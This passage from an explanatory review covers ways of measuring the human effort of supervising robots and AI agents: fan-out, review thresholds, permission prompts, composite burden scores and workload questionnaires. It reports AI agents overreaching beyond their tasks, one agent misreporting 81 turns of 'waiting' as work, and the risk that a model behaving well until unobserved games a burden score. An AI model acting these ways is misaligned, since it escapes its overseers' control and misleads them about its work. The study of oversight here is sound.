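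At first the researchers measured neglect time without users. They gave a robot a random starting place and goal, then timed how long it kept going. The results did not fit the equation. The researchers had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention to it, and videotapes of people using the robots showed that the measured times were too long. People saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. They often didn't trust a robot to get around a small obstacle, so they gave it nearer goals. Neglect time in use therefore depends on the person as well as the machine. A developer who distrusts a coding agent may check it every five minutes even if it could safely run for thirty.

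Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. The equation became:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot is already working. A car is moving nearly all the time its driver is steering, whereas a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. The 2003 formula is the special case in which the robot works throughout the interaction.

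The researchers considered two ways to measure fan-out. One is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. This directly measures how much extra robots help, but it requires many trials at every team size. The other is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. This needs far fewer trials, although the surplus robots may distract people. Both methods give wrong results if the task has no room for more robots. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they got in each other's way and the measured fan-out was low, so the researchers spread them around the edge.

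They chose to count active robots. Interaction time takes place largely in the operator's head, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, and treated the result as a score for comparing interfaces. They called this score interaction effort. If the equation holds, the score should be the same for all three types of robot, because the interface is the same. Eight people competed in each round of races, with 18 robots and 10 targets:

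| Share of maze blocked | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Calculated interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied about sixfold across the table, while interaction effort stayed near 3 and did not differ significantly between the robots in either round. This supports the equation, although eight people are too few to rule out modest differences. In a further round, a smaller screen forced people to scroll, and interaction effort rose by 25–46%, as it should with a worse interface.

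The score is the average gap between commands, calculated by dividing activity time by fan-out. If each command keeps a robot active for 14 seconds and five robots are active on average, the person must be giving a command about every 3 seconds. The gap includes daydreaming as well as reading and planning, which may be why the early trials went badly. Some of the paid students made little effort, which distorted the results, and the researchers then introduced races with cash prizes. An office using this method on AI agents would need people who were busy throughout, or it would count their idle time as interaction.

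The equation also worked less well when fan-out was close to 1. With the small screen, people using simple robots had a fan-out of 1.12, and their interaction effort was higher than with the other robots. One robot kept them so busy that they mostly entered commands and planned very little.

### Why each extra system costs more than the last

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

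- **Monitoring and selection:** reviewing all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next.
- **Context switching:** recalling what that robot was doing and what its problem is.
- **Problem solving:** working out what it should do.
- **Command expression:** entering the instruction.

Someone with one robot does little monitoring or switching, but both increase as the number of robots rises. The researchers saw signs of this when they varied the speed of the bounce robots. At the slowest speed, fan-out was 4.44 and interaction effort was 3.51. At the fastest, fan-out was 1.62 and interaction effort was 2.53. Interaction effort was about 40% higher when people were handling more robots, though the change in speed may have had other effects.

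A trial with one system therefore tends to overstate how many systems a person can run. If supervising several complaint agents raised instruction time by 40%, from 2 minutes to 2.8, fan-out would drop from 5 to 3.9.

Software can do some of the selecting. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the options with a guard watching security cameras. Showing each camera in turn takes no effort from the guard, but a fast intruder may slip past. Showing the camera with the most movement works better, except in a windstorm, when the guard sees only waving trees. Automatic selection can also make context switching take longer, because the person has to work out why the software chose that case.

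Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that when an operator switches to a robot, its performance may keep falling while the operator gets up to speed. The operator therefore has to return before performance reaches the minimum, which shortens the usable neglect time.

### Measuring spare attention with a second task

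A log shows when someone clicked or typed, but not whether they were thinking about the system in between. Researchers can estimate how much attention the system takes by giving the person a second task and measuring how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic, sorting objects or reading email. In one experiment they describe, people did arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. They solved many more problems and drove slightly better when the form of control was more autonomous.

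Suppose a reviewer solves 30 sums in ten minutes with nothing else to do, and 24 in ten minutes while supervising an agent. The reviewer is working through the sums at 80% of the normal rate, so free time is about 0.8 and attention demand about 0.2. If the agent's neglect time is 8 minutes, interaction effort is 8 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2 minutes.

That figure is only a stand-in for free time. A reviewer who puts the sums first will appear to have plenty of spare attention while missing the agent's errors, so the experimenter has to check that the main work stays equally good. The choice of secondary task also matters, because sums may interfere with planning more than with watching a screen. Olsen and Goodrich therefore recommend the method for comparing interfaces and do not treat the result as an exact amount of time.

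Some jobs already include a second task. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested people who corrected errors in live captions while following the content. Their corrections may have improved the captions, but they answered an average of 4 comprehension questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who did no correcting.

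### When the systems differ or depend on one another

The fan-out formula assumes identical systems. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues propose checking that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Adding up attention demands can miss cases where it is too short. Suppose a research agent needs 10 minutes of attention and then runs for 50, while a customer service agent needs 1 minute and then runs for 5. Each has an attention demand of about 0.17, so the two together seem to need only a third of a person's time. But if the person spends 10 minutes on the research agent, the customer service agent needs attention again after 5, and customers will have to wait unless the person breaks off halfway.

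The formula also assumes that no system's performance depends on another's. If two robots push a box together, the box stops or turns as soon as the operator neglects either of them, however well each robot drives alone. Similarly, if one coding agent changes a function that another is building on, the second agent's work may become wrong at once, however long its neglect time was when tested alone. Correcting one agent can then require the person to recheck the others, so the total attention the agents need is no longer the sum of what each needs alone.

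### Supervising AI agents

Developers of AI agents often keep neglect time short on purpose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people responsible for 86 agent systems in live or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Teams interviewed for the same study said they set such limits to make the agents more reliable. The limits therefore show how long developers let agents run, which may be much less than how long the work would stay acceptable.

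A step can also take anything from a second to several minutes, so we can't convert these figures into attention demand. Frequent short checks can take the same total attention as occasional long ones. Checking an agent for 1 minute after every 4 minutes of work gives an attention demand of 0.2, and so does a 12-minute review after every 48 minutes. But the frequent checks break the person's free time into pieces too short for most other work. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates.

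In longer runs, it is hard to tell when neglect time has ended. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped visibly when they were stuck, but an AI agent can stay busy long after its work has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors through 95 failed runs, using an AI model to read each record. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error showed in the result was 67% of the run. In an hour-long run, that would mean an error after about 11 minutes that stayed hidden for another 40. One agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which a measure of activity would count as work. Because all these runs failed, the figures do not give the neglect time of a typical agent, but they show that timing an agent until it stops can greatly overstate neglect time.

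In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at one company who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. They started extra sessions mainly to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting for an agent, so they spent that time on more supervision.

All 14 people described coordinating and monitoring the sessions as a burden, and their accounts match the parts of interaction time that grow with fan-out. They missed agents' requests for input and later found the sessions stuck. One could not remember or find the instructions from the first window when they returned to it. Dependence between agents also caused trouble. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output, and one had found that reconciling overlapping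 changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. These people usually chose to run three sessions, but nobody tested how well they supervised them.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans how to divide the work and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on one set of tasks with the tool and up to 20 minutes on a similar set without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the peak number of agents they ran at once averaged 3.25, compared with 2.31 without it. They also reported much less effort in keeping track of the agents. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or significantly more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone off course.

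The trial left out code review and merging, which take up much of a developer's attention in real work. A team that used this result to plan for three agents per developer would be assuming that review takes no attention.

### The cost of correcting a draft

When an AI system produces text, much of the human work is correction. Translators have studied this for decades as post-editing, which means fixing a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's three categories of effort. Technical effort is the number of edits. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find errors and decide how to fix them. Temporal effort is the total time, including the time spent on both.

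Keystrokes are one measure of a translator's technical effort, but they don't measure how much thinking a machine's draft saves. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators needed 1.33 keystrokes per character of the original when they worked from scratch and 0.54 when they corrected a machine's draft, a reduction of 59%. The same paper cites a reduction of only 23% for a literary text.

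*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced the most widely used measure, the edit rate. It is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's version into the corrected one, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. If a system writes "The insurer will pay the claim after 30 days" and an editor changes "after" to "within", that is one edit in nine words, a rate of 1/9, or 0.11. If the editor cuts "We are pleased to inform you that your claim is approved" to "Your claim is approved", that is seven deletions (ignoring the capital letter) for four remaining words, a rate of 1.75.

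The second correction has an edit rate almost sixteen times as high, but the editor can make it in a few seconds by selecting the words and pressing perhaps one key. The change from "after" to "within" may have taken ten minutes of reading the policy. An edit rate also omits changes the editor tried and then undid, because it compares only the two finished versions. If the editor studies a sentence and decides it is correct, the edit rate is zero.

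Vadehra and colleagues had eight professional editors correct 17,367 versions of sentences, some of which grammar software had already processed, and recorded how long each version took. Deciding whether a sentence needed any correction was among the biggest influences on editing time, along with rephrasing and changing punctuation.

Researchers sometimes use long pauses in typing as an indirect sign of mental effort, as *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes, but a long pause can also be an interruption such as a phone call. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of translators, removed pauses of more than 5 minutes from its editing times, and Vadehra and colleagues discarded any correction that took more than 250 seconds. Such limits exclude breaks, but they also exclude some of the time people spend thinking hardest. An office that times its own reviewers should state its limit and check whether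 a different one would change the result.

Differences between people can also hide differences between systems. *QE4PE* tested whether highlighting likely errors made translators faster, and found that the translators' individual speeds mattered more than the type of highlighting. On biomedical texts, two thirds of those who edited with highlights were slower than they were without them, and some took twice as long. Highlighting can add to the load it is meant to reduce, because it gives people more to check.

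### Time spent reviewing AI-written code

Much of the work in code review, as in post-editing, leaves no trace in the text. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but some participants saw passages labelled as AI-generated that others saw without the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a passage of 25 lines but made little difference for very short passages.

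Many participants said they reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent longer on it. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read in detail, and the label did not change the length of the jumps. Distrust may explain only part of the extra time. The label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Comparing code with an instruction takes time even for someone who trusts the author. Because none of the code came from an AI system, the experiment measures the effect of the label and does not show whether AI-written code is harder to check.

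Studies of real projects cover far more code but rarely record attention directly. They mostly use pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before merging them into the shared code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviews of AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of discussion than reviews of human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. The difference is about a fifth of a round. The study covered 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A round may be a one-word reply or the result of an hour's analysis, and some of the added messages came from the AI agents.

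Time to merge can make agents' pull requests seem to take less of reviewers' time than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found shorter times, but the overall difference was negligible and the agents' changes involved fewer lines. Time to merge also includes nights, weekends and waiting in a queue, and it can be short because nobody looked at the change.

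Records suggest that this happens often. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and only 16% had one in which a person took part. Some developers will have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that a person checked is probably higher than 16%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. A project that started reviewing agents' code during those months would record more review time per change even if the code had become easier to check.

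*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses review activity as a rough measure of human attention in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line. But reviewers would also comment less if the code were cleaner, or if automated tools caught small faults before a person read it.

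## Comparing systems at the same quality of result

People can reduce the burden of oversight by checking less, so a fair comparison of two systems holds the quality of the final work fixed. An evaluator sets a quality target for what the person and system produce together, then measures how much human work each system needs to reach it.

The joint result depends on more than how accurate the person and the AI system each are. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that risk falls mainly when the two make different mistakes. A reviewer who goes wrong on the same files as the agent adds work but catches few of the agent's mistakes.

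### How READY sets the amount of review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, propose a procedure for comparing systems at the same quality of result. They call it READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case, and the office then either accepts the result or sends it to a person. The review rate is the share of cases the office sends to a person.

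The office needs something to base that choice on, which Chatrath and colleagues call a routing signal. This is a number that should be higher when the agent is more likely to be right. In their study it is the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the agent states in its own report. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent on cases with known answers. For each case, record the routing signal and whether the agent was right.
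2. Choose a threshold. Accept every case whose signal reaches it, and send the others to a person.
3. Calculate the joint success rate at that threshold.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds, and pick the cheapest one that meets the target. If every review costs the same, this is the one with the lowest review rate.
5. Freeze the threshold and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The formula for step 3 is:

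R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

Here R is the joint success rate, c is the share of cases the office accepts automatically, and a is how often the agent is right on those cases. The review rate is 1 − c, and a_h is how often the outcome is right after a person reviews the case.

Step 5 is needed because a threshold may do best on one set of cases by luck and then do worse on the next. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for the limited number of test cases. A system qualifies only if this bound meets the target. They also aim 5 percentage points above the target when choosing the threshold. With this margin, 95% of their chosen thresholds passed the final test, compared with 46% without it.

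The evaluator can try every threshold on the same saved runs, because the review happens after the agent has finished. If people intervene during the work instead, their corrections change what the agent does next, so the evaluator needs separate runs for each way of overseeing it. Chatrath and colleagues describe this second case but did not test it.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two claims agents are each right 75% of the time, reviewers correctly decide 95% of the cases they receive, and the office wants 85% of its final decisions to be right.

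The first agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so the cases the office accepts without review are right 75% of the time at any threshold. Reviewed cases are right 95% of the time, so the office has to review half of all cases to reach 85% overall (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.85).

The second agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. At one threshold, the office accepts 70% of its cases without review, and 82% of these are right. Reviewing the other 30% is enough: 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.859. On 1,000 claims, reviewers handle 300 files for the second agent and 500 for the first.

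The second agent's stated confidence is useful as long as it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even if the percentages are inaccurate. For example, the answers it gives with 60% confidence might be right 80% of the time.

### Sixteen systems on the same clinical cases

Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records. One type of question is whether an intensive care patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot be determined". The researchers used half of the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. They set a target of 76% and assumed reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

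| System | Accuracy without review | Review rate | Joint success | Lower bound | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

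Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. The researchers attribute this to the difference in quality between the two routing signals. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60% (chance is 50%). Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so a buyer cannot infer it from a benchmark score.

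However, the two systems' results were not of equal quality, because both overshot the target and Sonnet 5 did so by more. An agent's confidence scores take only certain values, such as 85%, 90% and 95%, so the review rate moves in jumps as the threshold rises. These jumps can make comparisons misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus has a better routing signal than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, but its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points and required nearly twice as much review.

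It is fairer to compare the lowest review rates at which the systems actually reached the same joint success. To reach 80%, Sonnet 5 needed a review rate of 12.0% and GPT-5.4 needed 29.3%. To reach 85%, they needed 29.6% and 59.2%. At the same quality, GPT-5.4 therefore needed at least twice as much review, a much larger gap than the headline figures indicate. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers read them directly off the test cases.

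GLM-5.2 shows why the lower bound matters. Its joint success was just above the target, but with so little review, that result depended almost entirely on the agent's own accuracy, and 375 cases were too few to estimate that accuracy precisely enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only workable threshold required reviewing every case.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a correct result. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent made a disqualifying procedural error, sometimes even though it reached the correct answer. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the review rates at the 76% target rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and the gap between them halved.

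Stated confidence is not always the best guide to which cases need review, either. As a check, the researchers tried a rule that also sent every "cannot be determined" answer to a person. The average review rate across all systems and targets fell from 53.0% to 48.9%, because those answers were right only about half the time. The researchers had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time.

### When review success is only assumed

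Nobody reviewed the cases in this study. The 90% review success is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. The review rates below are again for the 76% target:

| Assumed review success | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The difference between the two systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers but becomes very large with weaker ones. The assumed accuracy of reviewers also limits what any system can achieve. If reviewers get 90% of their cases right, sending them more cases cannot raise the joint success above 90%.

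To address this problem, Chatrath and colleagues report each system's break-even review success, the lowest review success at which the frozen threshold would still qualify. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. In the claims example, ignoring sampling error, it is 92% for the second agent, since (0.85 − 0.7 × 0.82) / 0.3 = 0.92. The first agent needs the full 95%. An office whose reviewers turn out to get 93% right could therefore use the second agent at its chosen threshold but not the first.

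The break-even figure turns a hidden assumption into a requirement that an office can check, but someone still has to check it on the kind of cases that reviewers receive. A good routing signal sends them the hard ones. The published results imply that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were right on only about 55% of the cases they passed to reviewers, so a success rate measured on ordinary files would probably be too high.

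In the claims example, a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong decisions and overturns 1% of right ones would get about 92% of outcomes right on a random sample of the second agent's claims, a quarter of which the agent decides wrongly. Among the claims this agent sends for review, about 41% are decided wrongly, and the same reviewer would get only 87% right. In a test on random files, the reviewer would therefore appear to just meet the break-even, despite falling well short of it on the files sent for review.

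Review can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers for an environmental AI model that was right on 93% of the cases it passed to them. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The paper concludes that reviewers' accuracy should be measured by auditing their decisions.

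Review success may also fall as reviewers tire. If so, the agent that needs more review would get worse review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with a simulated reviewer, but nobody has yet matched the simulated fatigue to that of real people.

A review rate also counts every case as the same amount of work. Suppose the 500 files from the first claims agent are a random mix and take 6 minutes each, while the 300 from the second are mostly difficult and take 12. Reviewers then spend 50 hours on the first agent and 60 on the second, although the second has the lower review rate. READY can use a different amount of review work for each case, but the clinical study had no data on review times.

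### Fewer prompts, weaker protection

Review rates suit work that people check at the end. Many agents instead ask for permission as they work. A good joint result then means that the agent does what the task requires without taking actions nobody asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both, along with the load on the user.

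The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

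- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Model screening:** an AI model let 8 required actions through and passed the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant.
- **User-written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

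| Average per participant | Approval of each action | Model screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

User-written rules produced 39% fewer interruptions than approving each action but let through more overreach, so the two designs can't be compared on prompt count alone. After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between user-written rules and model screening was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants let nearly all the required actions go ahead in every design, which rules out the possibility that a design blocked overreach only by blocking everything.

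Writing the rules also took time, which offset most of the time saved on prompts. Participants with rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, 31% less than those who approved each action, but setting up the rules took roughly another 31 seconds. The net saving was about 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with use, since people write the rules once but continue to answer prompts. That is plausible, but a one-day simulation could not test it.

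In the group that wrote rules, participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. The experiment does not show why. People who have written rules may feel protected by them, but this group also answered prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", so the two rates are not directly comparable. Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs.

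There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. No real money or data was at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. "Overreach" is also a strict standard. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of each group approved when asked. Some participants probably welcomed the help, so not every overreach action was a failure of oversight. Still, the rules group had the highest approval rate for every other action, including deleting an old work timesheet and posting publicly that the user was away.

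### Putting burden into a single number

A buyer with several systems to compare may want one score that combines prompts, minutes and difficulty. Two recent proposals show what this involves.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, compare the burden of overseeing an agent with the burden of doing the task by hand. They add up four quantities, each multiplied by a weight:

H = w_f·F + w_t·T + w_d·D + w_a·Q

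F is how often people intervene, T is the time they spend supervising, D is how complex their decisions are, and Q is the load of auditing the work and being accountable for it. The relative burden, P, is H divided by the same sum for a person working without the agent. A P of 0 means no oversight, and a P above 1 means the agent makes more work than it saves.

The comparison with manual work is valuable because an agent can need little attention per prompt and still take longer to supervise than the task is worth. Interventions, minutes and complexity are hard to add together because they have different units. The weights determine how many minutes one intervention counts for. Wu and colleagues leave the weights to the evaluator and describe their formulas as illustrative.

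The weight given to each intervention can reverse a ranking. Suppose a batch of claims takes 400 minutes by hand. One agent needs 10 interventions and 100 minutes of supervision, and another needs 40 interventions and 60 minutes. If an intervention counts as much as one minute, the first agent has a relative burden of 0.275 and the second 0.25. If it counts as much as two minutes, the figures are 0.30 and 0.35, and the first agent has the lower burden. The supervision minutes may also include the time spent intervening, which the sum would then count twice.

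Wu and colleagues then combine burden with the value of the result in what they call the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λ·P

U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much value one unit of burden cancels out. Subtracting the burden is better than ignoring quality, but it doesn't hold quality fixed. An agent with a value of 0.6 and a burden of 0.3 scores higher than one with a value of 0.5 and a burden of 0.1 only if λ is below 0.5. Less oversight can therefore make up for worse work, at a rate the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator measures value partly by how useful people find the agent, as Wu and colleagues suggest, errors that nobody notices may not lower the score.

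Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, use a simpler score. They studied small language models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when there is only one. Their measure of burden is:

B = (W + c·I) / N

N is the number of tasks, W is how many of them the overseer watched, I is the number of interventions, and c is how much an intervention counts relative to watching a task. This c is unrelated to the c in READY. They set c at 2 without deriving that value.

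The choice of the weight c can also determine whether a system meets its target. Zavattari and colleagues modified the models to ask fewer needless questions, and required the burden to fall by at least 50%. In one run of 200 tasks, the published scores imply that the number of tasks the overseer watched fell from 77 to 44 after the change, and the number of interventions from 15 to 5. The burden fell by 49.5% with c at 2, which was below the target, but would have fallen by 51.6% with c at 3.

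The overseer in these tests is a computer program. It watches less as its trust grows, and failures on tasks it doesn't watch carry no penalty. A model that behaves well for a while and then fails unobserved would therefore get a good score. This is the same flaw as cutting burden by checking less. The formula also gives a needless question the same weight as a wrong action, although the wrong action is usually worse. Human annotators largely agreed with the program about when to intervene, but nobody checked whether the score matches the burden people experience. Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report total failures alongside the score. In the run that narrowly missed the target, total failures fell from 38 to 15.

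Weights set by hand can also perform badly in the related task of deciding which cases people should review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* included a hand-weighted score for this, and other methods beat it at every review rate shown.

Some weights can be measured. If watching a task takes an office 2 minutes and an intervention adds 6, then c is 3, and the score multiplied by 2 is the average number of minutes per task. The office can then simply report the minutes, together with the joint success achieved. Complexity and accountability have no natural unit. To weight them, somebody has to judge how many minutes of easy work equal one hard decision, and a reviewer and a finance director may well disagree. An office that still wants a single score can recalculate it with several plausible sets of weights and check whether the same system scores best each time.

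## Asking people about workload and trust

Logs record what people did and how long they took, but not how hard they found it. Two reviewers may each spend eight minutes on a file and make the same few clicks, while one works comfortably and the other is at the limit of what they can keep in mind. The usual way to detect this difference is to ask them. Questionnaires need no equipment and cover things logs miss, such as frustration and time pressure. But people answer from memory, use rating scales differently, and cannot report errors they never noticed.

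### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) lists aviation, driving and healthcare among the fields that use it. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales, each a line divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100.

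In the original version, the person also weights the scales. Six scales make 15 pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. Following NASA's manual, the evaluator multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

Suppose a claims reviewer has just finished a batch of the agent's decisions and answers as follows:

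| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How well they did (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 70 | 3 | 210 |
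| Frustration | How irritated or discouraged they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Sum | | 310 | 15 | 980 |

The weighted score is 980 / 15, or 65.3. The unweighted score is the average of the six ratings, 310 / 6, or 51.7. Most of the gap comes from the physical demand rating, which is low because reviewing claims takes almost no physical effort. That rating pulls down the unweighted score but has no effect on the weighted one.

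The performance scale is easy to misread because high numbers mean poor work. If this reviewer thought 100 meant "good" and marked 60 instead of 40, the weighted score would rise to 68.

The usability firm MeasuringU notes that many researchers skip the weights and call the result the "raw" TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) explains that they do so because weighting takes time and because, in some studies, the two scores correlated so highly that the weights seemed redundant. But the two versions can rank systems differently. Suppose a second agent lowers this reviewer's mental demand from 80 to 60 but raises frustration from 50 to 80. The unweighted score rises from 51.7 to 53.3, while the weighted score falls from 65.3 to 60.7.

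The weights are also crude. People cannot mark a pair as a tie, so if their choices are consistent, the six weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, whatever the task. Mental demand can therefore never count for more than a third of the score, even in a job that involves little else. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the weights for tasks in which the six scales differ noticeably in importance.

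An office comparing two agents can reasonably use the unweighted version, as long as it also reports the six ratings. The average doesn't distinguish time pressure, which a manager would address by shortening the queue, from frustration, which a manager would address by fixing the software. The office should not compare its unweighted scores with weighted ones from another study. If it wants weights, one set per person is enough for similar tasks, because NASA found that collecting new weights for every variant of a task made the score only slightly more sensitive.

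### One-question scales

Six ratings are too many to repeat every few minutes, so researchers sometimes use a single one. The Bedford scale, which grew out of work with British test pilots, rates how much spare capacity a person had, from 1 to 10. The person reaches the rating by answering up to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload was tolerable. On the Rating Scale Mental Effort, the person marks a line from 0 to 150, with labels from no effort to extreme effort.

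It is unclear how much is lost by asking for a single rating of overall workload instead of using the TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* cites work by Hendy and colleagues suggesting that one rating may be enough. However, NASA's manual reports that TLX scores varied substantially less from rater to rater than single ratings did. This difference matters most when different people rate different systems, because personal rating habits largely cancel out when the same people rate both.

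A one-question scale is therefore a good choice when the same people give many ratings and the office only needs to know whether the load is rising. The Bedford scale is good for judging whether a reviewer could take on a second agent, because it measures spare capacity. The effort scale is better for detecting when a long shift is getting harder. The six scales are the better choice when the office needs to know what makes the work hard.

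### Criticisms of the NASA-TLX

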